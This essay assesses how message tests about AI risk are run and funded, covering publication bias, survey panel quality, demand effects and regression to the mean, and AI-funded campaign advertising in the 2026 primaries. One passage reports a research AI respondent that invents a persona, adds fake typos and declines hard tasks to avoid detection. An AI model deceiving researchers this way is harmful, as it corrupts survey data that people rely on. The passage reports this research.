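Many tests of AI messages come from organisations with an interest in the result. The Existential Risk Observatory wants people to worry about extinction, Teneo sells advice on choosing messages, and Blue Rose Research works for Democrats. Academics have no clients, but they can publish a striking result more easily than a dull one. Most errors in message tests are unintentional, though, and they can enter a study at any stage from funding to headline.

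### Who pays and what gets published

A sponsor can get a misleading result without falsifying anything, through its choice of which arguments to test, who writes them, what to ask afterwards and whether to publish. Readers can sometimes spot a biased script, as ITIF did with Blue Rose's claim about vanishing jobs, but they can't check a test that was never published.

Suppose a message really raises support by 3 points, and 100 organisations each test it on 300 readers and a control group of 300. About 11 of them will find a statistically significant rise, averaging about 10 points. If only those 11 tests are published, the message will look three times as effective as it is, even though every published test was honest.

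Hewitt and colleagues point out that a campaign may withhold the results of a failed test to avoid embarrassment, but may also withhold those of a successful one to stop opponents from copying it. We therefore can't assume that the unpublished tests of AI messages were all disappointing.

Their own study avoided this problem by including every eligible experiment, but it had an interested party too. Three of its eight authors worked for Swayable, which sells message tests, and a fourth had worked there before. Swayable stands to gain from the conclusion that campaigns should spend over 10% of their media budgets on experiments. The study is easier to trust because its data are public. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* lists six corrections, most of them checked against those data, and none changes a conclusion. One lowers the spread of true effects in the 2018 races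 from 1.5 points to 1.4. Another raises from 32% to 39% the maximum share of the differences in advertisements' effects on vote choice that the advertisements' features could explain.

Preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and methods before they collect data, helps reveal missing results as well as changed hypotheses. For example, researchers publicly registered job-loss experiments in Latin America and Guangzhou and have apparently not published the results, though they may not have finished. Outsiders have no such record of a campaign's private tests.

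### One text for a whole argument

An experiment that compares one misuse text with one loss-of-control text can't separate the effect of each argument from the effect of the way it is written. One text might persuade more people because it has a better opening line, a more sympathetic victim or fewer long words.

The size of this error depends on how much the effects of different texts vary when they make the same argument. If s is the standard deviation of those effects and k is the number of texts per argument, then the gap that writing alone would typically create between two equally good arguments is:

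gap from writing = s × √(2 ÷ k)

Nobody has measured s for texts about AI, so the 1.4 points from the 2018 advertisements is a rough stand-in. That figure could be too high, because the advertisements differed in subject as well as writing, or too low, if opinions about AI are easier to change.

| Texts per argument | Typical gap from writing alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 points |
| 3 | 1.1 points |
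| 10 | 0.6 points |
| 20 | 0.4 points |

The number of respondents doesn't appear in the formula. With a million readers and one text per argument, researchers would measure the 2-point gap very precisely and still mistake it for a difference between the arguments.

The remedy is to write many texts for each argument, which needn't require more respondents. With 2,000 people, researchers comparing two arguments could write one text for each and have 1,000 people read it, or write ten texts for each and have 100 people read each one. Both designs give each argument 1,000 readers, so chance differences between respondents matter about equally, but the second cuts the error from differences in writing by two-thirds. It can't show which individual text is best, because 100 readers per text are too few.

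The texts also have to be a fair sample of how people make the argument. Each side should have several writers, preferably ones who believe what they are writing, and the texts should be similar in length and format. The margin of error has to allow for differences between texts as well as between respondents. Otherwise it applies only to those texts, and another set might reverse the result.

In Wilson's pilot study, 100 people each read one of four texts about catastrophic risk, but the texts differed in more than their argument. People given the text about expert opinion took 1 minute 37 seconds on average to finish the whole survey, while those given the story about gradual loss of control took 4 minutes 11 seconds. The story also included a racing argument, in the form of a debate about whether slowing down would let rival companies and countries get ahead. Its higher score could come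 from its length, the story form, the debate or the idea of losing control. Wilson rightly suggests that a future study represent each argument with several pieces of material.

Results from real advertisements support the same conclusion. Swayable's *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* reports the average performance of political advertisements by issue, but warns that these averages mostly reflect the quality of the messages that campaigns happened to test. The best tenth of advertisements persuaded people whatever the topic. Swayable sells the service that would find those advertisements, but the warning is more credible because it makes the company's own averages look less useful.

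Most experiments on AI arguments can't clearly separate the effect of an argument from the effect of how it was written. AI Impacts, Roniger and Teneo each used one text per argument or tone. Hoes and Gilardi used five headlines per group, which reduced the effect of any one clumsy headline, but everyone in a group read the same five. Trippenbach and colleagues used three messages per theme, still too few to cancel out differences in writing.

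### Who answers

Most AI message tests use opt-in panels. Paying people for each survey rewards them for finishing quickly, and sometimes for lying about themselves to qualify for more surveys.

Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, traced one finding to this source. In an earlier experiment on a cheap panel, people who said they had postgraduate degrees were the most likely to agree with whatever statement they saw, which contradicted decades of research. In August 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment on the same panel and on a better one that could check people's education against its records. The pattern reappeared only on the cheap panel. Many of the self-reported postgraduates had probably been inattentive or lying.

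Screening out respondents who failed any attention check weakened the false pattern but didn't remove it. Only 41% of respondents on the cheap panel passed all the checks, compared with 66% on the better one.

False answers distort results about small groups the most. If 1% of respondents work in AI and another 2% falsely say they do, two-thirds of the "AI workers" in the results do not work in AI.

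AI could make online survey data much less reliable. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. It tailored its answers to an invented age, income and education, and made typing errors. To avoid suspicion, it usually declined tasks that most people can't do, such as writing code in an old programming language. Each survey cost about 5 cents to complete, while a typical survey pays respondents $1.50.

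Careless respondents and crude bots mostly add noise, which makes a message's effect harder to detect. Westwood's bot could make an effect look bigger, because it often guessed what the researchers hoped to find. In an experiment on whether Americans are more willing to attack a country that isn't a democracy, the effect was about 10 points among people and 34 among the bot's invented respondents. If such bots made up 5% of a sample, a true 10-point effect would appear as 11.2 points. The distortion depends heavily on the study. In a second experiment, on welfare, the bot exaggerated the effect by only 3 points.

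It isn't clear how many bots like this answer real surveys, and Westwood doesn't claim they dominate. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human. The study also flagged about 16% of 400 responses from a 13th company, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were so poor that they probably came from old-fashioned scripted bots.

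Prolific, the panel that many AI message tests use, paid for that study and built the detection tool it tested. The tool correctly sorted 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people, but Westwood objects that outsiders can't test it. A bot designed to evade the tool might also fool it more often than the bots in Prolific's test did.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues argue more convincingly in *Reply to Westwood* (2026) that completing a survey, which Westwood showed a bot can do, is easier than joining a managed panel, building up a believable history and staying undetected for months. Two of the five authors have worked for or advised Prolific, but the distinction is still sound. Respondents on the better panels are probably still mostly human, though that could change quickly as AI agents improve.

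Respondents who use AI to write their answers are a more immediate problem. Westwood cites a 2024 study in which 34% of a Prolific sample admitted using AI for open-ended questions, and *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) describes the practice as increasingly common. This matters less for ratings from 1 to 7 than for research on the reasons people give for dismissing extinction warnings, because a chatbot may supply a reason the respondent never had.

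Researchers can protect themselves by using randomly recruited panels like NORC's, or by repeating an important result on a second panel. Fraud can come from people as well as bots. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, one research team invited suspected bots to video interviews and found that they were people.

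### How researchers ask

Some people tend to agree with any statement. Researchers can measure this agreement bias by showing half the sample a statement such as "AI will escape human control" and the other half its opposite. If 55% agree with the first but only 45% disagree with the second, the bias is 10 points. In experiments using political rumours, Cruz and colleagues found a bias of about 12 points on the cheap panel and 5 on the better one.

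Agreement bias inflates poll results more than treatment effects, and it probably inflates the AI Policy Institute's highest figures. In a randomised experiment, both groups answer the same question, so subtracting one group's average from the other's removes most of the bias. Pollsters who want to reduce it usually offer both positions and ask respondents which is closer to their own view.

Critics of survey experiments more often worry that respondents guess the purpose and give the answer they think the researchers want. Someone who has just read about killer robots and is then asked to rate their concern about AI can easily guess the purpose. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested this worry with over 12,000 people by repeating five well-known political experiments and telling randomly chosen participants what the researchers expected to find. The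 effects didn't change. Even offering people money to confirm the hypothesis didn't consistently change the results.

A more recent review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, also concludes that these effects are probably limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them. People seem to adjust their answers to suit researchers less than researchers feared, and less than Westwood's bot does.

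This reassurance applies mainly to experiments with a control group, which the Existential Risk Observatory's 2023 studies lacked. Without one, a few respondents who give the answers they think are wanted can create a rise that researchers will count as persuasion.

### Wilson's 79%

After reading one of Wilson's texts, 79% of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. The figure could be high even if the texts had very little effect on their concern.

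The main problem is that the study had no control group, so we don't know how many people would have reported more concern after reading something unrelated.

The answer options were also skewed towards a rise in concern, since three of the five meant "more concerned". Someone who picked at random would report more concern 60% of the time. On Wilson's scale, which runs from −1 to 3, random answers would average 1.0, and the actual average was 1.5.

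People who chose their answers carefully may still have been describing how worried they already were. Graham and Coppock found that this happens less if people can first state their opinion. They recommend asking for someone's current view and then what it would have been without the information. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* reports that during the COVID-19 pandemic, 39% of people said a new variant had made them more concerned when asked directly, compared with 17% under the two-step method. People can misjudge what they would have thought, so the 17% isn't exact either, but a similar proportional drop would take Wilson's figure from 79% to about a third.

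Other weaknesses matter less. Some of the 20 friends and relatives who took part had listened to Wilson talk about AI for months. But even if all 20 said they were more concerned, 59 of the other 80 participants (74%) did too. Wilson says the texts were randomly assigned, but they were in four separate surveys, and the write-up doesn't explain how people were assigned to each survey. This could affect the comparison between texts, but not the overall 79%.

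A better version was affordable. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 participants on Prolific, or about $1.57 each. At that price, an experiment with 400 people reading a text and 400 in a control group would have cost about $1,260. It could have reliably detected an effect of 0.2 standard deviations by asking everyone how concerned they were, without asking them to judge whether their concern had changed. Wilson called the study a pilot and published all four texts and the questions, which makes its faults easy to find.

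### How quickly persuasion fades

Most AI message tests can't detect whether effects fade, as those of the job-loss speeches did, because they have no follow-up survey. The Existential Risk Observatory didn't measure how long the effects it found lasted. In its summary, it cites earlier research to say that about half of such effects tend to persist, but it doesn't say for how long.

To find out whether the effect lasts, researchers have to contact the same people again. The initial sample has to be large, because some participants will not come back and a smaller effect is harder to detect. If half of the effect remains, detecting it takes four times as many people.

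Survey effects shrink in real campaigns partly because they fade, and partly because people look away from advertisements or see them between two others. The errata to Hewitt and colleagues' study give a conversion factor of about 100, so an advertisement that shifts vote choice by 1.5 points in a survey would shift it by about 0.015 points in the field. That factor is a rough calculation, and nobody has estimated one for messages about AI. Across 49 field experiments, Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact in American general elections almost always fails to persuade meaningful numbers of voters, though views on AI rules may be less settled than vote choices.

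A survey experiment could still identify the best message if the effects of all messages faded at the same rate. Hewitt and colleagues assume in their simulations that weak and strong advertisements lose the same proportion of their effect, but this is untested for messages about AI. A shocking story about a rogue AI might fade faster than an explanation of why companies can't control their models, and researchers could then pick the wrong message if they measured opinions only after five minutes.

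### Why winners do worse when repeated

When a test compares many messages, the winner is usually a fairly good message that was also lucky. Its readers happened to be slightly more worried than average, or slightly more generous with their answers. A repeat with new readers keeps the quality but not the luck, so the score usually falls. The expected fall depends on how much of the variation in scores is real:

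expected score in a repeat = average of all messages + r × (winner's score − average)

r = s² ÷ (s² + e²)

In this formula, s is the standard deviation of the messages' true effects, and e is the typical error chance adds to each score. If the true effects differ widely and the test is large, r is close to 1 and the winner keeps most of its lead. If the effects are nearly equal and the test is small, r is close to 0.

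A hypothetical test compares twenty messages with an average effect of 2.3 points and true effects that vary by 1.4 points, as in the 2018 advertisements. If 280 people read each message and answer an evenly split yes-or-no question, chance typically shifts each score by 3 points, and r is 0.18. The highest-scoring message will average about 8.5 points in the first test but only about 3.4 in a repeat. With 2,500 readers per message, it would average about 5.5 points at first and 4.4 in the repeat.

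Luck probably also inflated the result for Teneo's public services argument, which raised support for AI in Britain by 10.4 points. The average effect of Teneo's five arguments was 4 points. The spread of the five results implies an r of about 0.6, so the expected rise in a repeat is about 8 points. But five results are too few to estimate the true spread reliably. If arguments about AI differ only as much as the 2018 advertisements did, the expected rise is about 5 points.

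The best protection is to test the leading messages again on new people and publish the second result. One COVID-19 message lost its advantage when researchers retested it. If researchers don't repeat the test, they can at least publish every message's score and use the formula to shrink the winning score.

Researchers can also favour a result by how they count responses. For one of its measures, the Existential Risk Observatory counted participants as more aware if their estimate of extinction risk rose, and as unaffected if it stayed the same *or fell*. Under this rule, a video can never appear to reduce awareness, and random increases count as successes. In the AI Impacts survey, 20% of people raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, which would count as a 20% success rate under this rule. The Observatory also published the average change, which is the better figure because it takes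 falls into account.

### Safeguards in the main AI studies

The table lists studies roughly from most safeguards to fewest. A dash means there is no clear evidence either way. Studies near the bottom can still be useful, because focus groups and polls can answer questions that aren't about persuasion.

| Study | Random groups | Control group | Preregistered | Full wording published | Behaviour measured | Run or funded by |
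|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battiston and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | — | Signatures, but not for each speech | Academics |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Yes | Yes | Yes | — | No | Academics |
| Social Change Lab | Yes | — | Yes | — | Signatures | Research group on social movements |
| Teneo | Yes | Yes | — | Yes | No | Communications consultancy |
| Roniger | Yes | Yes | — | — | No | Master's student |
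| Hou and colleagues | Yes | Neutral articles | — | — | No | Academics |
| AI Impacts | Apparently | Text about music | — | — | No | AI research group |
| Blue Rose Research | Apparently | Apparently | — | Examples only | No | Firm that works for Democrats |
| Wilson | By Wilson's account | No | — | Yes | No | Advocate of AI safety outreach |
| AI Policy Institute | No | No | — | Yes | No | Advocacy group |
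| Existential Risk Observatory | No | No | — | Yes | No | Advocacy group |
| Stone | For one question | No | — | — | No | Diffusion, with Minderoo Foundation money |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | No | No | — | — | No | Campaign agency, think tank and foundation |
| Kestin and Soares | No | No | — | — | No | The speaker and his interviewer |
| Engagious | No | No | — | — | No | Message-testing firm, sponsor not named |

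## How campaigns have used the results

Campaigns rarely explain why they changed a slogan, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a message test influenced the change. Good evidence would be a test result, a message that changed afterwards, and a statement or internal memo that connects the two.

### Did a test change the message?

Engagious says it rewrote its script after the first round of dial tests failed. But it didn't name a sponsor, so we don't know whether any campaign has used the new script.

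Trippenbach and colleagues used the results of their MaxDiff test to recommend campaigning on jobs and children. In their summary, they describe the test as validating conclusions they had drawn from psychology and opinion surveys, so it probably strengthened a view they already held. The summary doesn't show that any campaign has followed the advice.

The clearest change of message came from Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI rules. It is a super PAC, which means it can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and its funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its main target in 2026 was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate and New York legislator behind the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. An early advertisement argued that such laws would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to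 Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

Another attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a technology company that works with the immigration agency ICE. CNN's Wright quotes the line "ICE is powered by Bores' tech" and notes that one of Leading the Future's founders also co-founded Palantir.

Immigration raids are probably a better subject for an attack in a Manhattan Democratic primary than state rules on AI. A message test may have shown this, or a consultant could have guessed it. Nothing public seems to document the reason for the switch.

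### Two polls of the same primary

Some of the research that campaigns publish is just flattering polling. Leading the Future's main rival is Public First Action, which wants stronger AI rules and has received $40 million from Anthropic. In early 2026, each group gave a reporter its own poll of the Bores race. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* gives the results:

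| Candidate | Public First Action's poll | Leading the Future's poll |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | 20% | 11% |
| Micah Lasher | 19% | 6% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 18% | 23% |
| George Conway | 13% | 13% |

Lasher won the primary in June. If each poll questioned about 500 voters, a 9-point gap in support for Bores would very rarely occur by chance. Undecided voters may explain part of the gap. The four candidates' shares add up to 70% in the first poll and 53% in the second, so the first pollster may have pressed harder for an answer.

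Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First, told Transformer that after nearly $2 million in attacks on Bores, the result was that "he's leading the primary". A single poll can't show that the attacks backfired, because we don't know how Bores would have done without them. Public First Action's network had also spent about $600,000 supporting him.

### Advertisements that left out AI

Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that both networks of AI-funded groups often ran advertisements that never mentioned AI. Leading the Future funded advertisements that praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First Action's committees also changed what they said about Donald Trump to suit the audience. The Texas Tribune (2026) had reported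 similar advertisements in Texas by April, and Wieder quotes one that praised an Oregon Democrat for "standing up to big pharma".

Safe to Say, a newsletter that gives campaigners talking points, falsely makes the stronger claim that the two sides spent $175 million on the primaries "without running a single ad about AI". Groups focused on AI had raised more than $175 million by February but had spent only $9.36 million of it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' total spending on the primaries at $50.7 million. At least one advertisement, the "patchwork" one, was about AI law.

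Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, has also argued about AI openly. In August it announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for data centres, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. It argued that America should build what it needs to lead the world in AI while protecting families and communities (Axios, *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*, 2026). WIRED (2026) describes a campaign that recruited influencers to post messages in favour of AI. One influencer declared themselves "Team USA" in the innovation race.

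Leading the Future and Public First Action's committees both left AI out of their election advertisements, most likely because few voters count it among their top issues. Tests showing that voters disliked its position might explain Leading the Future's choice, but not that of Public First Action's committees, since large majorities support safety rules.

A group that wants to elect a friendly legislator has little reason to talk about AI if another subject wins more votes. It may also prefer not to draw attention to who is paying. A group could have either reason without testing any messages, so its silence about AI isn't good evidence of what its private tests found. Other campaigns evidently expected the subject to help, since many ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account.

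Leading the Future may also have cared about how politicians would react. Sledge describes a model that cryptocurrency companies developed in 2024, in which an industry builds a huge fund and punishes candidates who favour unwelcome rules. Other politicians can learn to fear the fund whatever its advertisements are about. A test of voters' reactions alone would not measure that effect.

By late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. That's plausible, but the same money may achieve more in safe-seat primaries, which usually decide who goes to Congress and have fewer voters.

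Some Republicans also saw public opinion as a threat. NPR (2026) obtained a memo in which the party's Senate campaign committee called data centres a "sleeper issue for the entire election cycle". Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, who had championed data centres as lieutenant governor, has since introduced a bill to protect households from the higher electricity bills they can cause. He denied that his position had shifted. The memo is evidence that the committee was worried, but not that it had tested messages.

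### Leading with present harms

Campaigners who want stronger rules disagree about what to tell the public first. Those who favor present harms rely on the MaxDiff ranking and the British trial, both of which placed extinction last. Trippenbach and colleagues expect concern about everyday harms to make AI a more important political issue and create "policy demand" for broader safeguards.

The 2026 forum post against opening with extinction adds cases in which a campaign about one harm led to a much broader law. Its main example is Molly Russell, a British girl whose death a coroner linked partly to online content. Her father's campaign first focused on harmful Instagram posts, but the Online Safety Act that followed covers far more. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal the law, but Parliament rejected repeal and the government has since tightened the law.

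The post's other main example is California, where legislators passed a privacy law in a week to keep a stricter version off the ballot. About twenty states then copied it.

These successes were chosen in hindsight, though, and both laws still deal with roughly the kind of harm that prompted them. According to the post, its least proven claim is that rules for everyday harms overlap with rules for the most powerful AI. The post also cites a fall from 67% to 36% in concern about losing control of AI, but that fall is doubtful.

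One commenter who agreed with the post thought extinction risk was massively overblown and would never join a movement devoted to it, partly because such a movement might help companies with their marketing. The same commenter would gladly join a movement about harms that are already visible. Another person asked which harms and measures the commenter had in mind. A campaign would need a good answer to that question, because supporters who think extinction is a fantasy may not back a rule meant mainly to prevent it.

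Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion between striking Hollywood writers, communities fighting a data centre and researchers who write about the singularity. Holding a coalition of these groups together may require tact. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* advises against constantly correcting people's worries about data centres, because doing so sounds condescending.

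### Leading with extinction

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks people who fear extinction should say so. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, he argues that people tend to sound slightly off when they make arguments they privately consider secondary, so listeners conclude that they are confused or hiding something. He adds that rules against deepfakes or AI-assisted terrorism wouldn't stop companies from building superhuman AI, and that there may not be time to lead the public towards the subject over several years.

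His evidence comes mainly from conversations with officials. At one dinner, guests brought up terrorists using AI, and an elected official replied that he was more worried about self-improving AI that could wipe out humanity and might exist within three years. At least one politician, then, already took the argument seriously, but he may not be typical, since politicians who come to dinner to discuss AI are probably more interested in it than most.

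Researchers could test Soares' point about honesty by showing everyone the same message about jobs, then telling a random half that the group behind it mainly fears extinction. If that half trusted the group much less, leading with jobs would be riskier than it looks from the rankings.

However, no ranking of messages can settle Soares' other main objection. Suppose a jobs message collected five times as many signatures as an extinction message, but its petition was for a retraining law. Soares could accept the result and still consider the campaign a failure. To answer him, people who lead with present harms would have to show that the extra support eventually extends to the rules he wants.

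Gabriel Alfour, who devised the plan that the campaign group ControlAI uses to approach legislators about extinction, makes a different case in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026). He thinks most people and policymakers have never heard of the risk, so campaigners should inform them rather than search for a more respectable argument. The headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi give this some support, but they measured beliefs, and the extinction argument did badly in the British trial, which measured willingness to act.

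### Leading with a rule

Campaigners can also talk more about the rule they want than about the threat. Safe to Say recommends comparing AI with other industries, which have to meet safety standards, and pointing out that 84% of Republicans already agree that AI needs them. It advises against the phrase "AI safety" on the grounds that it is becoming partisan. With this approach, people can support inspections because of scams, viruses or rogue machines, and the campaign doesn't have to settle which matters most.

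Safe to Say cites a study of 60,000 people in which replacing "ban" with "standards" shifted support by 9 to 20 points. It describes this as one word choice, but a ban and a standard are different policies, so a group that wants to halt AI development can't win support for a halt by calling it a standard. Voters surveyed by the AI Policy Institute also preferred standards.

The newsletter also tests its advice on simulated audiences of congressional staff, reporters and voters. These tests are cheap and may catch an obviously bad phrase, but simulated people can react differently from real ones, as Westwood's AI respondent did.

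A popular but vague rule is also easy for opponents to adopt. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reports that Leading the Future's nonprofit arm told policymakers in advertisements that protecting children, jobs and intellectual property required AI standards. The network wants a national standard partly to replace differing state laws, some of which are stricter than anything Congress has passed. Support for "standards" could therefore help either side, unless the campaign explains what companies would have to do.

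### The case against a popular movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that safety advocates shouldn't build a mass movement with any of these messages, because useful policies change too quickly. A movement that had demanded a pause at the level of GPT-4, for example, would now have an unworkable demand, and supporters often see a change of demand as betrayal. Supporters also can't see whether the risk of extinction is falling, whereas road-safety campaigners can watch deaths fall and move on from seat belts to speed limits.

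Leicht expects stronger popular causes, such as hostility to big companies, to take over such a movement. He also fears that it would undermine existing support. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 against blocking state AI laws, and Leicht thinks it did so partly because senators believed the public opposition was spontaneous. If funders had organised it, opponents could have dismissed it as fake. Protesters' mistakes would also damage the reputation of experts who work on the same subject.

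He prefers separate groups with narrow causes, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has campaigned against AI-generated sexual images of children, or artists working on copyright. In practice, this resembles leading with present harms, but doesn't try to bring everyone into one movement.

One reader replied that changing demands can suit populist movements, since much of the coalition behind Brexit later regrouped around new complaints. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that safety advocates may need a broader base to get what they want. Leicht may be right that politicians discount organised support, but the effect depends on how much they discount it. If they count a thousand prompted letters as a hundred spontaneous ones, a campaign that can prompt ten thousand still gains the equivalent of a thousand spontaneous letters.

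### Results outside surveys

Bores' race is the best-known field result, and both sides have reason to interpret it in their own favor. The two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, and he lost. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. The attacks may well have made him famous. But Public First's spending and months of news coverage could also have helped him, and his opponents' advertisements may also have lost him votes.

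The result is also weak evidence of whether voters wanted AI rules, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centres.

In Utah, Doug Fiefia won a state Senate race after criticising AI money in politics and defying White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. But Karianne Lisonbee lost to Representative Blake Moore after trying to make a proposed data centre a central issue in their race.

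Leading the Future did better in Republican primaries than in Democratic ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026). That could mean its advertisements persuaded Republicans, or that it picked candidates who were already likely to win. In July, Axios judged in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) that candidates were not definitively winning or losing on AI alone.

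Build American AI recruited more than 500,000 supporters, mostly through advertisements that asked people to help America "beat China" and keep AI jobs at home. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* estimates that the advertisements cost $500,000 to $600,000 and had 10 to 12 million views. If nearly all the supporters came from the advertisements, each supporter cost about a dollar, and roughly one view in 20 to 24 led to a sign-up.

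Advertisements that use a racing argument can collect names cheaply, but without results for a different message, we can't tell whether the one about China and jobs did better than another would have. Typing an email address also doesn't show much commitment. Some of the advertisements urged Congress to act, so people may have thought they were asking for stricter rules. Carson called the list "vaporware". By comparison, one supporter counted a little over 1,000 people who had committed to a march on Washington named after Soares' book, but marching takes far more effort than signing up to a list.

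ControlAI's work with legislators is the most encouraging field result for leading with extinction. According to the forum post that opposes this approach for the general public, three ControlAI staff persuaded over a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to publicly back AI safety measures. The post gives no estimate of how many would have agreed after hearing about jobs or biological weapons instead. ControlAI could find out by randomly choosing which argument opens each meeting and counting how many legislators then give their support. With 300 legislators hearing each argument, it could reliably detect a difference of about 11 percentage points.
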